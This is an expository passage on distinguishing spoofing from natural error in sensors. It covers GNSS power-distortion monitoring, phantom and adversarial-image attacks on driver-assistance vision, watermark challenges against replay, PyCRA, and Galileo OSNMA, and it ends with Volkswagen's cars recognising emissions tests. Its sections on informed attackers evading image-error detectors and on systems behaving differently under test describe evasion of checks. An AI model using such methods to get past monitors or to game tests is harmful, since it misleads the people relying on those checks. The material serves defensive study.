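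In a city, buildings reflect the signal, so the receiver gets one or more echoes slightly after the direct signal. This effect, called *multipath*, skews the peak, so the receiver misjudges the arrival time and reports the wrong position. A *carry-off* spoofing attack distorts the peak in much the same way. The spoofer transmits a copy of the genuine signal, lines it up with the original and then gradually shifts it, and the receiver follows the copy to a false position. *A Combined Symmetric Difference and Power Monitoring GNSS Anti-Spoofing Technique* (Wesson, Evans and Humphreys, 2013) points out that spoofing looks like a single reflection in the equations for the received signal.

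Wesson, Gross and colleagues (2017), in *GNSS Signal Authentication via Power and Distortion Monitoring*, therefore use one formula for echoes, spoofing and jamming:

$$r(t) = r_A(t) + r_I(t) + r_N(t)$$

Here $r_A$ is the authentic signal, $r_I$ the extra signal and $r_N$ noise. Three numbers describe the extra signal: its power relative to the authentic signal, its delay and its phase. An echo always arrives late, and it is weaker than an unobstructed direct signal because it travels further and loses energy when it reflects off the wall. A spoofed signal can arrive early or late, but it must be at least as strong as the authentic one to capture the receiver reliably. If the extra signal is more than two *chips* (elements of the sequence) away from the authentic one, it no longer overlaps with the authentic peak, and Wesson and colleagues count it as jamming.

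### Why a spoofer leaves distortion or excess power

The *power-distortion detector* that Wesson and colleagues built on this model takes two measurements. The first is the total power in the satellites' frequency band. The second compares the correlation $\xi$ at two points equally far to the left and right of the peak:

$$D = \frac{|\xi(-\tau_d) - \xi(\tau_d)|}{\sigma}$$

where $\tau_d$ is the distance of each point from the peak and $\sigma$ is the normal noise level. A symmetrical peak gives a $D$ close to zero, and a skewed one gives a larger value.

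The table shows a simplified case with eight satellites, using signal and noise levels from Wesson and colleagues' simulations. The extra signal arrives 0.3 chips late. The skew is the difference between the peak's two sides as a share of its height, for a satellite whose two signals are in phase. For the power figures, the phases are assumed to vary between satellites. Power ratios are in decibels (dB), where 20 dB is a factor of 100 and 1 dB is an increase of about 26%.

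| Extra signal | Skew of the peak | Rise in total power |
|---|---|---|
| Echo, 21 dB weaker than the authentic signal | 2.5% | under 0.01 dB |
| Spoofed copy, 1 dB stronger | 16% | about 1 dB |
| Spoofed copy, 20 dB stronger | 2.8% | about 13 dB |

A spoofer cannot avoid both skewing the peak and raising the total power. A spoofed copy only slightly stronger than the authentic signal skews the peak about six times as much as the echo does. A much stronger copy causes almost no skew, because the receiver turns down its gain and the authentic signal nearly disappears, but it raises the total power to about twenty times the normal level.

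Neither received power nor signal distortion is a good enough measurement alone. Solar radio bursts and the small illegal jammers that some drivers carry also raise the power, so an alarm based only on power would either go off constantly in a city or need a threshold so high that it missed subtle spoofing. An alarm based only on distortion would respond to severe echoes and miss a powerful spoofer.

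A spoofer could escape both measurements by removing the authentic signal. It could cancel the signal by transmitting its exact opposite, which requires knowing the path to the victim's antenna to within centimetres, or block the antenna, which requires access to it. Wesson and colleagues assume that cancellation is impractical and that guards or fences prevent blocking, but they concede that their detector could not catch a perfect cancellation.

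### Four regions

Each pair of distortion and power measurements is a point in a plane, which Wesson and colleagues divided into regions for clean signals, multipath, spoofing and jamming.

1. They simulated 100,000 cases across the four categories, with 20 noisy measurements of each.
2. They cut the plane into small cells and assigned each cell to the category with the most simulated points in it.
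3. They reassigned cells along the borders whenever this lowered the average cost of mistakes.

Wesson and colleagues set the penalty for missing a spoofer at 1, for a false alarm at 0.4, and for confusing spoofing with jamming at only 0.2, because the receiver stops reporting a position in either case. In a refined version, the penalty also depends on how much harm the particular signal does. For the simulation's prior probabilities, they assumed a heightened threat, with 60% of readings clean, 20% affected by multipath, 5% spoofed and 15% jammed. They suggest raising the prior probability of spoofing when a receiver enters an area where spoofers have been active.

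Clean signals have normal power and little distortion, while multipath adds distortion at roughly normal power. Spoofing tends to raise both power and distortion, while jamming raises power without distorting the peak much.

Wesson and colleagues simulated a cautious spoofer who imitated echoes as closely as the physics allows, and they simulated the echoes that most resemble spoofing. They did not want to rely only on recordings of past attacks, which might not include the next kind of attack.

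The method is unreliable where buildings block the direct signal. An echo can then be stronger than what remains of the direct signal, and nobody can reliably tell such an echo from weak spoofing. Wesson and colleagues therefore exclude moments when the direct signal has lost more than 6 dB. In their simulations of city streets, this removed up to 90% of the moments for satellites low in the sky, but less than 1% for satellites almost overhead.

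### Results on recorded signals

Wesson and colleagues tested the detector on 27 recordings: three clean, 14 with heavy multipath from streets in Austin, Texas, six of spoofing and four of jamming. Gross, Kilic and Humphreys (2017), in *Maximum-Likelihood Power-Distortion Monitoring for GNSS Signal Authentication*, then replaced the distortion measurement and ran the same tests. Their version samples the correlation at 11 points rather than comparing two, fits the shape that a single undisturbed signal would have, and uses the residual as the measure of distortion.

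The table gives the percentage of readings that received each label, first for the original detector and then for the improved one. It leaves out one unusual spoofing recording in which the attacker partly cancelled the authentic signal.

| Detector's label | Clean | Multipath | Spoofing | Jamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100 / 85.0 | 87.2 / 43.4 | 0 / 0.01 | 0 / 0 |
| Multipath | 0 / 15.0 | 12.3 / 56.3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
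| Spoofing | 0 / 0 | 0.57 / 0.31 | 17.8 / 82.9 | 0 / 21.8 |
| Jamming | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 82.2 / 16.8 | 100 / 78.2 |

The original detector raised an alarm on every spoofed reading but labelled 82% of them as jamming. The spoofed copy causes little distortion at the start, when it lies exactly on top of the authentic signal, or late in the attack, when the two have moved apart. The two comparison points sit close to the peak and pick up the distortion only in between. With 11 points, the improved detector recognises it over a longer stretch of the attack. (Cryptographic checks on the signal are weakest in the early stage of a carry-off attack, where this detector is strongest.)

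Gross and colleagues' improved detector correctly labels a larger share of spoofed readings than the original, but its "spoofing" label is less reliable. With the prior probabilities that Wesson and colleagues assumed, a reading that the original detector labels as spoofing has an 89% chance of being spoofed. The chance is 55% for the improved detector, because it also labels more than a fifth of jammed readings as spoofing. Both detectors distinguish spoofing from echoes very well, so the label is strong evidence of spoofing if an investigator has ruled out jamming. Otherwise, it is better treated as evidence of some kind of interference.

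A false alarm rate of 0.57% would still be a nuisance in a receiver that takes ten readings a second from every satellite. Wesson and colleagues calculate that if the receiver raised an alarm only when the signals from six of 20 satellites triggered the detector at once, echoes would cause a false alarm only about once every two and a half years. This assumes that echoes affect each satellite's signal independently, but a tall building can disturb several signals together, so false alarms may be much more frequent.

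The test conditions were favourable in other ways too. All but one of the spoofing recordings contain extra noise from the spoofing equipment, which makes the attacks easier to detect. Wesson and colleagues also removed moments when ordinary city interference raised the power, so that the street recordings would contain only multipath. This was reasonable for a test of mislabelling, but a receiver on a real street also picks up that interference.

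### Low-cost receivers at Jammertest

The power-distortion detector needs correlation values at several points, and many devices do not provide them. Ordinary smartphones, for example, do not, according to Argo, Nardin and colleagues (2026) in *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices*.

Kriezis, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers*, used a commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) receiver that costs less than $400. They relied on the signal-to-noise ratio that the receiver reports for each satellite, rather than on distortion. When a jammer adds noise, this ratio should fall by about 1 dB for every 1 dB rise in received power. If the power rises and the ratio stays too high, the receiver is probably tracking a strong false signal. The method raises an alarm when the power is 1.92 dB above normal, and classifies the interference as spoofing if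 the ratio is higher than jamming would allow.

Outdoor receivers at Stanford University measured less power by day than by night because heat weakened their amplifiers. Kriezis and colleagues corrected this natural error through calibration with more than 300,000 readings from all seasons.

They tested the method at Jammertest, an annual event at Bleik in Norway where organisers jam and spoof navigation signals on a published schedule. Over two days in September 2024, the receivers correctly indicated whether there was interference more than 99% of the time. Most also labelled jamming correctly about 99% of the time. But one receiver labelled two types of jamming as spoofing about half the time, probably because its power measurement was too coarse for the signal's structure.

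Recognising spoofing was harder. The organisers spoofed by *meaconing*, or picking up real satellite signals and rebroadcasting them. Three receivers labelled this correctly 53%, 65% and 67% of the time when they used a geostationary satellite, which stays fixed in the sky and has a steady signal. With ordinary GPS satellites, whose signals vary much more as they move, the figures were 0%, 0.1% and 2.9%.

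In two of the seven spoofing tests, the receiver never locked on to the false signal from the geostationary satellite, so the method could not use it to recognise the spoofing. A receiver that doesn't lock on to a false signal has no false position to report, so some of these misses would matter little to someone investigating a false alarm. The tests took place under open sky, so they don't show how often echoes in a city would cause the method to give a wrong result.

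Kriezis and colleagues suggest checking each spoofing label against the receiver's computed distances to the satellites and against neighbouring receivers. Neighbouring receivers would be useful because most spoofing seen in practice covers a wide area and has no particular target.

A forged signal does not prove an attack, however. At a navigation conference in Portland in 2017, somebody failed to shut down a signal simulator properly. As Argo and colleagues recount, numerous phones within about 10 metres locked on to its signals and showed the wrong date or time. A perfect spoofing detector would have correctly flagged those signals, but the cause was still a natural error because nobody meant to deceive the phones.

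### Projected people and road signs

A camera has no reference signal to compare its image with. Pedestrians vary in shape, clothing and lighting, so engineers have to look for signs that an object in the image is not solid or does not belong in the scene.

*Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) studied how driver-assistance systems (ADAS) respond to phantoms, its term for flat images of people or road signs projected or displayed near a road. Two commercial systems, the Mobileye 630 and the one in the Tesla Model X, treated phantoms as real objects even when they appeared for only a few milliseconds. A road sign hidden in an advertisement on a digital billboard made Tesla's Autopilot stop the car suddenly.

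The defence is a set of small neural networks that each examine one property of the object: its light, surface, depth or context. A projected pedestrian may be brighter than a streetlamp could make a real one, and the bricks of the wall behind may show through the coat. The figure is also flat and may appear at a height where nobody could stand. A further model combines the four results. In the researchers' tests, this combination recognised 99.4% of phantoms and rejected no real objects. An earlier version of *Phantom of the ADAS* reports a score of 0.99 for a detector that used only context, surface and reflected light, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

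These results are strong, but a test without false rejections doesn't show that their rate is zero, and a car's camera films far more real pedestrians than phantoms. Rejecting a real pedestrian, even rarely, would be dangerous in a system that decides whether to brake, but it would matter less to an investigator who uses the model only after a false alarm.

The model separates phantoms from real objects, but an investigator needs to separate deliberate spoofing from natural error. A shadow that the car mistook for a pedestrian is neither a phantom nor a real object. The networks might well flag it as a phantom, because it is flat and the road surface shows through it. They would presumably also flag a life-size photograph on the back of a bus.

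*bAdvertisement* (2022) extends the attack from projectors and screens to printed advertisements with a hidden road sign. The attacker need not be present when the car reacts, and neither the printing house nor other drivers notice anything. An investigator therefore can't rule out spoofing just because nobody was at the roadside. Unlike a projection, though, a printed advertisement is usually still there to examine the next day.

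Attackers can also weaken the traces that manipulation leaves. *PHANTOM* (2025) tests flat pictures distorted to look solid from the driver's viewpoint. They fooled several object detectors with different designs, so running a second detector on the same camera image would not necessarily have exposed them. The features a network computed from an image with such a picture were also nearly identical to those from the original image, with a correlation of about 0.97. *PHANTOM* concludes that existing defences have practical limits and that training on examples cannot cover every geometry. *Ghost Attack* (2026), which fools face-recognition systems with a different optical illusion, attributes both problems to cameras reducing a scene to two dimensions. It argues that sharper sensors without proper defences are easier to deceive with a good image.

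LiDAR, which measures depth, offers a different kind of trace. A solid object blocks its laser pulses and leaves a shadow, an area behind the object from which few or no reflections return. False returns that imitate a car do not block anything, so the ground behind the supposed car still shows up. *Shadow-Catcher* (2020) looks for missing or abnormal shadows, but an ordinary street can also produce them. It sometimes flags a real object when a larger one stands behind it, because reflections from the larger object fill part of the shadow.

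### Phantom braking without an attacker

The Tesla phantom braking complaints are an example of false alarms with no sign of an attacker. When NHTSA opened its inquiry in February 2022, it had 354 complaints in a population of an estimated 416,000 cars, or roughly one for every 1,200. None reported a crash. Autoblog (2022) quotes the regulator as saying that the braking could come without warning and often happened repeatedly during a single drive.

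Repeated false alarms along a route are useful evidence of natural error. A projector or a doctored billboard affects cars at one place, whereas a weakness in the software can cause errors wherever the car drives. To make a car brake for nothing five times in 80 kilometres, an attacker would need five installations along the route or a way into the car itself, so natural error is a much simpler explanation. A single event at dusk near a billboard would be harder to judge.

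In January 2020, Nassi and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet encountered attacks of this kind in the wild. They thought attackers had held back because carrying one out risked exposing their identity, and that a projector or a hacked billboard would reduce that risk. If so, the prior probability of an attack could rise without any change in the cars. It was still very low when Tesla drivers were filing their complaints, although an attack that nobody recognised would have been counted among them.

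The complaints did not include the camera images that a phantom detector would need. Any images that had been kept were with the manufacturer, Tesla. More than two years into the inquiry, NHTSA was still asking Tesla to update its answers (*Information Request ID PE22-002-02*, 2024).

### Flipping the image

If an attacker instead makes an adversarial example by altering the pixels, the image has no suspicious brick pattern or missing shadow, but the classifier may behave oddly. Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, found that correct classifications tend to survive small changes to an image, such as a left-to-right flip or a slight zoom, while wrong ones tend not to, whether or not an attacker caused them.

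For each image $x$, the classifier gives a probability $F_c(x)$ to every class $c$. The method runs the classifier again on a transformed image $t(x)$ and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

$$D_{KL} = \sum_c F_c(x)\,\ln\frac{F_c(x)}{F_c(t(x))}$$

Suppose the classifier gives an image patch a 91% chance of being a pedestrian and a 9% chance of being a signpost. If the flipped patch gets 88% and 12%, the divergence is about 0.005. If it gets 40% and 60%, the divergence is 0.58. The method rejects the classification when the divergence exceeds a chosen threshold.

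Bahat and colleagues tested the method on several image collections, including ImageNet. Scored in the same way as the early phantom detector, it reached about 0.97 at telling correctly classified ImageNet pictures from ones that an attacker had altered to produce any wrong answer. The attacker did not know about the detector. For natural errors, the score was only 0.82 to 0.85, slightly better than distrusting the classifier when its confidence was low. A small neural network that compared the outputs for several transformations raised the score for natural errors to about 0.88.

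The method was designed to find errors, and its threshold gives the same output, "reject", for an attack and a natural error. But the size of the divergence gives some indication of the cause. When Bahat and colleagues plotted it for 5,000 ImageNet pictures, it was typically higher for attacks than for natural errors, with what they call "fairly good separation". One plausible reason is that an attacker's changes depend on the exact arrangement of the pixels, which flipping disrupts, while a classifier that mistakes a hummingbird feeder for a hummingbird will often make the same mistake on the mirror image.

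They give no error rates for this comparison, so nobody can compute a likelihood ratio from it. They suggest first rejecting attacks, based on their high divergence, and then using the small neural network to find natural errors. They report no test of this combination, and they warn that an attacker might make the network reject correct classifications.

Like the methods that look inside a network, this one is of little use against a good projection of a person. The projection still looks like a person when flipped, so it would probably give a low divergence.

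### Attackers who know the method

An attacker who knows which traces a detector looks for can try to avoid leaving them, and this is the strongest reason to distrust all of these traces. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten methods for detecting altered images and got past all of them. Bahat and colleagues recount that most of the methods worked well against attackers who did not know about them but failed easily against those who did. The least effective methods used a second neural network as the detector, and an attacker who can fool one network can generally fool two. Only one method forced attackers to make somewhat visible changes, and it did so only on a simple collection of handwritten digits.

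Bahat and colleagues ran the same kind of test on their own method, using an attacker who knew everything about the classifier and the detector. They set the threshold so the detector wrongly rejected 1% of images. For each image, the attacker tried to make the classifier give a particular wrong answer. The last column gives the average change per pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

| Attacker and detector | Attacks that got past | Average change |
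|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the detector, flip | 2% | 0.75 |
| Informed, flip | 100% | 1.64 |
| Informed, flip, adjusted detector | 53% | 7.54 |
| Informed, zoom, adjusted detector | 55% | 6.84 |
| Informed, small shift, adjusted detector | 84% | 4.17 |

The informed attacker always beat the basic version, and the changes stayed invisible. The adjusted version makes the comparison depend mainly on the few most probable classes, which are harder for the attacker to keep stable. With flipping, it stopped nearly half of the attacks, and the rest needed changes ten times as large as the unaware attacker's.

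Bahat and colleagues stress that people can see changes of that size. Nobody watches a car's camera images as it drives, so this would not prevent the braking, but it could help an investigator afterwards if the car saved the image. However, an attacker who would accept any wrong answer got past the detector with an average change of only 1.4, which is hard to see. Someone who only wants the car to stop for some kind of obstacle is closer to this second attacker.

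These results apply to attackers who can set every pixel and know the software in detail. Few people who want to fool a passing car have both that control and that knowledge.

The power-distortion detector holds up better because a spoofer on the ground can't switch off the satellite, whereas a person who alters an image controls all of it. In the recording that the earlier table left out, the spoofer partly cancelled the authentic signal in a laboratory. Wesson and colleagues' detector still labelled 76% of the readings as spoofing or jamming, and Gross and colleagues' detector labelled 66%. Both caught the attack soon after the spoofer began to move the false signal away from the true one. These rates are lower than the nearly perfect alarm rates on the other recordings, but detection did not collapse as it did in Bahat and colleagues' basic version.

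The advantage depends on keeping the attacker away from the antenna. Wesson and colleagues mention fishing vessel monitoring, where the people with a reason to cheat often control both the receiver and the antenna. A crew that wants to hide where it has been fishing can block all the satellite signals. The receiver then gets a single, undistorted signal at normal power, as it would in open water without spoofing.

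## Testing the source with a challenge

If a fishing crew blocks the real satellite signals and feeds its receiver a clean forged one, an investigator who only examines the forged signal will find nothing wrong. A challenge tests the source by changing something and checking whether the reading changes with it. For example, if an operator turns down the heater in a tank and the reported temperature doesn't fall, the report may not be coming from the tank. The change has to be unpredictable, because an attacker who knows about it in advance can forge a matching drop in temperature.

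Challenges help distinguish natural error from spoofing because most faulty sensors still respond to changes in what they measure. A thermometer that reads 3 degrees too high still goes up and down with the temperature of the tank, but a replayed recording from last month does not.

### A secret signal in the controls

In an automatically controlled plant, the controller can issue challenges continuously by adding a small random signal, called a *physical watermark*, to its commands. Mo and Sinopoli proposed this in 2009 to detect replay attacks, in which an attacker resends old measurements. A replay can hide sabotage, but it can also cause a false alarm if the measurements were recorded when a tank really was overheating.

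A heated tank with invented numbers shows how the watermark works. Let $x_k$ be the tank's temperature at step $k$, in degrees above its target. It changes according to

$$x_{k+1} = a\,x_k + u_k + w_k$$

where $u_k$ is the controller's command, expressed as the number of degrees it adds, and $w_k$ is a random natural disturbance. The controller receives a reading $y_k$, which equals $x_k$ when all is well, and sends the command

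$$u_k = -L\,y_k + d_k$$

The term $-L\,y_k$ is ordinary feedback that pushes the temperature back to its target. The term $d_k$ is the watermark, a half degree that the controller adds or subtracts at each step according to a secret coin toss.

Suppose $a = 0.9$, $L = 0.4$, and the tank is 2 degrees too warm. Feedback contributes −0.8 and the coin adds 0.5, so without any disturbance the next reading should be 0.9 × 2 − 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.5. If an attacker is replaying a recording in which the tank was also 2 degrees too warm but the coin subtracted 0.5, the next reading will be 0.5. Without a watermark, both readings would have been 1.0.

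One such mismatch proves little, because a natural disturbance could have cooled the tank by a degree. The controller therefore tests many steps together. It first removes the part of each reading that the previous reading explains:

$$s_k = y_{k+1} - (a-L)\,y_k$$

For a live reading from a healthy sensor, $s_k = d_k + w_k$. During a replay, $s_k = d'_k + w'_k$, where $d'_k$ and $w'_k$ are the watermark and disturbance from the day of the recording. The controller multiplies each $s_k$ by the current $d_k$ and averages the products. The average is about 0.25 for live readings, which is the square of half a degree. It is about zero for replayed readings, because the old coin tosses are independent of the new ones.

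A larger watermark makes the test faster but disturbs the tank more. The table assumes natural disturbances have a standard deviation of 1 degree.

| Size of watermark | Typical deviation from target | Steps needed for 1% errors of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.15 degrees | Test impossible |
| 0.25 degrees | 1.19 degrees | about 360 |
| 0.5 degrees | 1.29 degrees | about 100 |
| 1 degree | 1.63 degrees | about 32 |

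The half-degree watermark makes the temperature vary 12% more, even when there is no attack. If the plant stores the coin tosses along with the readings, an investigator can also run the test after the event.

### What a response proves

The same equations give the results for other causes. The table shows the long-run averages for the half-degree watermark.

| Cause | Average of $s_k d_k$ | Average of $s_k$ |
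|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | 0.25 | 0 |
| Thermometer reads 3 degrees too high | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Attacker adds 3 degrees to the reading in transit | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Attacker reads every command and simulates the tank | 0.25 | 0 |
| Replay of old readings | 0 | 0 |
| Thermometer stuck at 4 degrees above target | 0 | 2 |
| Heater stuck at its usual power | 0 | 0 |

An average product of 0.25 shows that the readings respond to the commands, but an attacker may still have altered them. An attacker who adds 3 degrees to live readings passes the challenge, with exactly the same averages as a badly calibrated thermometer. An attacker who can read the commands and knows how the tank behaves also passes, by calculating the correct response. The watermark therefore has to stay secret on the network as well as inside the controller.

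An average of zero means that the readings no longer respond to the commands, but natural errors can cause that too. A stuck thermometer is easy to recognise because its readings never change. A stuck heater is harder to distinguish from a replay, because the thermometer still works and reports a temperature that varies naturally. A defective network buffer that resends old measurements would produce a replay without an attacker.

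Taheri, Khorasani and colleagues (2020), in *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies*, similarly criticize an earlier scheme that periodically changes the control input, because it can mistake a fault for an attack. Their alternative compares estimates made at the plant and at the control station, and it allows for an attacker who can tamper with some, but not all, of the channels between the two.

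### Replay or bias fault?

After a watermark reveals a problem, operators still need to know whether to repair a sensor or respond to an attack. *Identification of Sensor Replay Attacks and Physical Faults for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Keliris and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for telling the two apart, assuming that the cause is either a replay attack or a *bias fault*, a constant error in one or more sensors.

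The two causes make the reading deviate from the plant's true output in different ways. During a replay, the controller receives the same readings as on the day of the recording, so it sends the same feedback commands. The recorded plant and the present one therefore get identical inputs. If they started in different states, the difference between them changes as it would if nobody were controlling the plant. Zhang and colleagues write the resulting deviation as

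$$a(t) = C e^{A(t-T_d)}\,\theta_a$$

Here $A$ describes how the plant behaves without control, $C$ describes what the sensors measure, and $T_d$ is the time of detection. The unknown $\theta_a$ is the difference between the two states at that time. For a bias fault, the deviation is a constant, $\theta_f$.

Suppose a tank left to itself loses 10% of its excess heat per minute. If the recorded tank was 10 degrees warmer than the present one when the watermark revealed the anomaly, the deviation shrinks to about 3.5 degrees after ten minutes, whereas a thermometer that reads 10 degrees too high is still off by 10 degrees.

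Operators can't observe the deviation directly because they don't know the true temperature. Zhang and colleagues therefore test the two explanations by elimination:

1. They run two estimators on the incoming readings. One uses the replay formula to estimate $\theta_a$, and the other uses the constant bias to estimate $\theta_f$.
2. From each estimate they compute a correction that should cancel the deviation if that explanation is right. What remains is a residual.
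3. They calculate a threshold for each residual that it cannot exceed under the right explanation.
4. If the replay residual exceeds its threshold, they rule out a replay and report a bias fault. If the bias residual exceeds its threshold, they report a replay.

Zhang and colleagues call the corrections in step 2 "watermarks" too, but these are computed in software and never reach the plant. The controller stops adding its original watermark at $T_d$, so this part of the method sends no new challenge.

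They prove that the method will identify the cause if, for at least one sensor $s$ at some time $t$,

$$|m_s(t)| \ge \bar\rho_s(t) + \epsilon_s(t)$$

where $m_s$ is the mismatch left when the method applies the wrong explanation, $\bar\rho_s$ is the threshold for that explanation, and $\epsilon_s$ allows for uncertainty about the plant's state at the start. The two kinds of deviation must be different enough, and large enough, to produce this mismatch. A well-insulated tank that loses almost no heat would be a difficult case, because the replay's deviation would then stay nearly constant, just like a bias.

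The thresholds also depend on limits that the operators must supply, such as the largest plausible bias. Zhang and colleagues say that cautious estimates are sufficient. But wide limits raise the thresholds, so the method may leave more cases undecided.

The simulated plant had three state variables and two sensors. In the attack case, the attacker recorded 49.5 seconds of readings and began replaying them at 50 seconds. In the fault case, the two sensors developed constant errors of 12 and 13 at 49 seconds. The method started at 50.2 seconds in both cases. Each time, one of the residuals for the wrong explanation exceeded its threshold while those for the right explanation stayed below theirs, so the method identified the cause correctly. The test had one run per cause, with no random disturbances in the model, and gives no error rates.

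The method leaves several cases undecided. If the original detection was itself a false alarm, both residuals stay below their thresholds and the method reports neither cause. If a bias fault begins during a replay, neither formula describes the plant, and Zhang and colleagues say their method cannot be used. They consider this combination improbable because a replay is short. They leave disturbances, which every real plant has, to future work.

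The method can also give a clear but wrong answer when the cause is neither a replay nor a bias fault. An attacker who adds a constant to live readings produces the same deviation as a bias fault, so the method would report a fault. That result is better understood as ruling out a replay, not all attacks.

### Switching off the probe

Some sensors can issue a challenge by themselves. An *active sensor*, such as a radar or an ultrasonic parking sensor, sends out energy and measures what comes back. If it stops sending at a moment nobody else can predict, the echoes should stop too, and anything it still receives must have another source.

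Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, describe a system based on this idea, called PyCRA, which they had first presented in 2015. The sensor multiplies its usual outgoing signal $A(t)$ by a random switch:

$$B(t) = u(t)\,A(t), \qquad u(t) \in \{0,1\}$$

A naive attacker keeps transmitting when the sensor's signal is off ($u(t)=0$) and is easy to detect. A better attacker watches the sensor's signal and stops transmitting as soon as that signal stops. But no physical device can switch off instantly, so a trace of the false signal briefly remains.

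The sensor's own signal also takes time to fade and can cover that trace. In one of Shoukry and colleagues' examples, the attacker's signal disappeared within 2 milliseconds, while the sensor's took about fifteen times as long. PyCRA therefore uses a model of the sensor to predict how its signal should fade, and subtracts the prediction from the measurement to get a residual $z$. It averages the squared residual over the last $T$ samples,

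$$g(t) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\tau=t-T+1}^{t} z^2(\tau)$$

and reports an attack if $g$ exceeds a threshold set according to the noise.

Shoukry and colleagues tested PyCRA on a magnetic wheel-speed sensor, the kind that a car's anti-lock brakes use to detect a skidding wheel. The sensor measures how often the teeth of a rotating metal ring pass by. The researchers mounted a ring from a Mazda RX-7 on a motor and placed a second coil nearby to inject false signals. In more than 30 experiments, PyCRA could reliably detect an attacker who took 500 to 700 microseconds to switch off when it sampled the signal 10,000 times a second. At 30,000 samples a second, it could detect an attacker who took 100 to 200 microseconds. According to Shoukry and colleagues, commercially available coils powerful enough for the attack take much longer than 200 microseconds to switch off.

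These figures also show that an attacker could beat the system with equipment that switches off between two samples, leaving no trace in the data. Faster sampling makes this harder, but the defence still depends on how fast the sensor samples relative to the attacker's hardware.

PyCRA can also make it harder for the attacker to know when to resume transmitting after a silence. The sensor restarts at a low amplitude, so its signal is hard to distinguish from noise. An attacker who starts too early reveals the attack, while one who waits gives the sensor some uncorrupted measurements. Shoukry and colleagues prove that halving the amplitude makes the attacker's delay four times as long. They also calculate the chance of exposing an attacker over repeated challenges. If the attacker has a 1% chance of starting too early each time, the chance of exposing the attack within 100 challenges is at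 least 63%.

The silences can also help recover the true measurement. If the incoming signal contains two frequencies, the true one fades with the probe as the model predicts, while the false one lingers. In over 90 further experiments, PyCRA usually needed an attacker delay of 10 to 15 milliseconds to identify the false frequencies accurately. An investigator who recovers the true wheel speed this way has something close to the ground truth that is normally missing.

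A signal during the silence is good evidence of an outside source, but it may not be an attack. Another car's parking sensor could send a pulse at the wrong moment. The source may also be inside the sensor, since an amplifier with a stuck output would keep producing a signal. Shoukry and colleagues acknowledge that temperature and ageing can make the sensor differ from its model. They calibrate the alarm threshold to allow for natural variation, which also makes an attack slightly easier to hide.

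PyCRA assumes that the attacker cannot access the sensor or alter the object the sensor measures. A metal sheet shaped to look like a car on radar would pass the test, because it reflects only when the radar transmits. Cameras and ordinary thermometers have no probe to switch off, so PyCRA can't protect them. Shoukry and colleagues expect the method to work for radar and ultrasound, but they tested it only on the magnetic sensor and radio-frequency identification tag readers.

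### Signed navigation messages

A satellite navigation receiver can't send a challenge either, because it only receives signals. The unpredictable element has to come from the satellites. Europe's Galileo system has offered Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) as an operational service since 24 July 2025. The trade magazine Inside GNSS (2026) describes Galileo as the first civilian system to provide cryptographically authenticated navigation data.

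Each satellite broadcasts a message with the orbit and clock data that receivers need to calculate their position. OSNMA adds a short authentication code to previously unused parts of that message. Galileo computes the code with a secret key and broadcasts the key a little later. The receiver stores the message, waits for the key, and checks that the code matches the data. It then uses a public key, obtained in advance, to check that the secret key came from Galileo.

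A forger learns the secret key too late to use it, provided that the receiver's clock is roughly correct. A receiver with a slow clock might accept a message forged after the key's release. *OSNMA definition, status and future developments* (Simon, 2026) lists time synchronisation among the service's requirements.

The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* states that a valid code guarantees that the message came from Galileo and nobody has modified it. The code does not authenticate the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate its position. An attacker who rebroadcasts genuine signals also rebroadcasts their valid codes, and a delay of one microsecond adds 300 metres to the apparent distance from a satellite.

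| Receiver's result | Possible attack | Possible natural error |
|---|---|---|
| Valid code, wrong position | Delayed rebroadcast | Echo from a building |
| Missing or incomplete code | Jamming, or a forger who left it out | Poor reception |
| Complete code that does not fit | Forged data | Outdated public key in the receiver |

A complete code that doesn't match is much stronger evidence of spoofing than a missing one, because a forger would usually struggle to produce a matching code and a working receiver should rarely see a mismatch. A missing code may just mean that the receiver doesn't support the service. ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* says that many receivers need a software update, and nothing more, to support it.

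The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) reports that all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have needed a tachograph with OSNMA since December 2025. A tachograph records a vehicle's driving, and a haulage company that wants to hide a journey has access to the antenna, just as a fishing crew does. OSNMA stops the company from forging navigation data, but not from feeding the tachograph genuine signals received elsewhere. One EU-supported project therefore combined OSNMA with other checks against spoofing.

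Galileo's next step is to authenticate the signal used to measure distance, as well as the message it carries. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025) explains that satellites will encrypt the code sequence of one signal component, which receivers will be able to use for ranging without storing a secret key. Internal tests with some satellites began on 3 December 2025, with encryption planned for the whole constellation during 2026. Encryption prevents a forger from generating the sequence in advance. An attacker can still relay the entire genuine signal, but this delays it, so the receiver will also need a clock accurate enough to detect the delay.

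### Volkswagen's emissions tests

A challenge fails if the party under test can recognise it. The best-known example is Volkswagen's diesel cars, which recognised the laboratory test, although the result was a false pass rather than a false alarm. The cars met US limits for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount in normal driving. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by analysing emissions outside the standard test. Volkswagen at first attributed it to technical faults.

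The technical explanation was plausible, because cold weather, steep hills and a worn catalytic converter can all make a car pollute more on the road than in a laboratory. But it also implied that emissions should depend on such conditions and not on whether the car was undergoing an official test.

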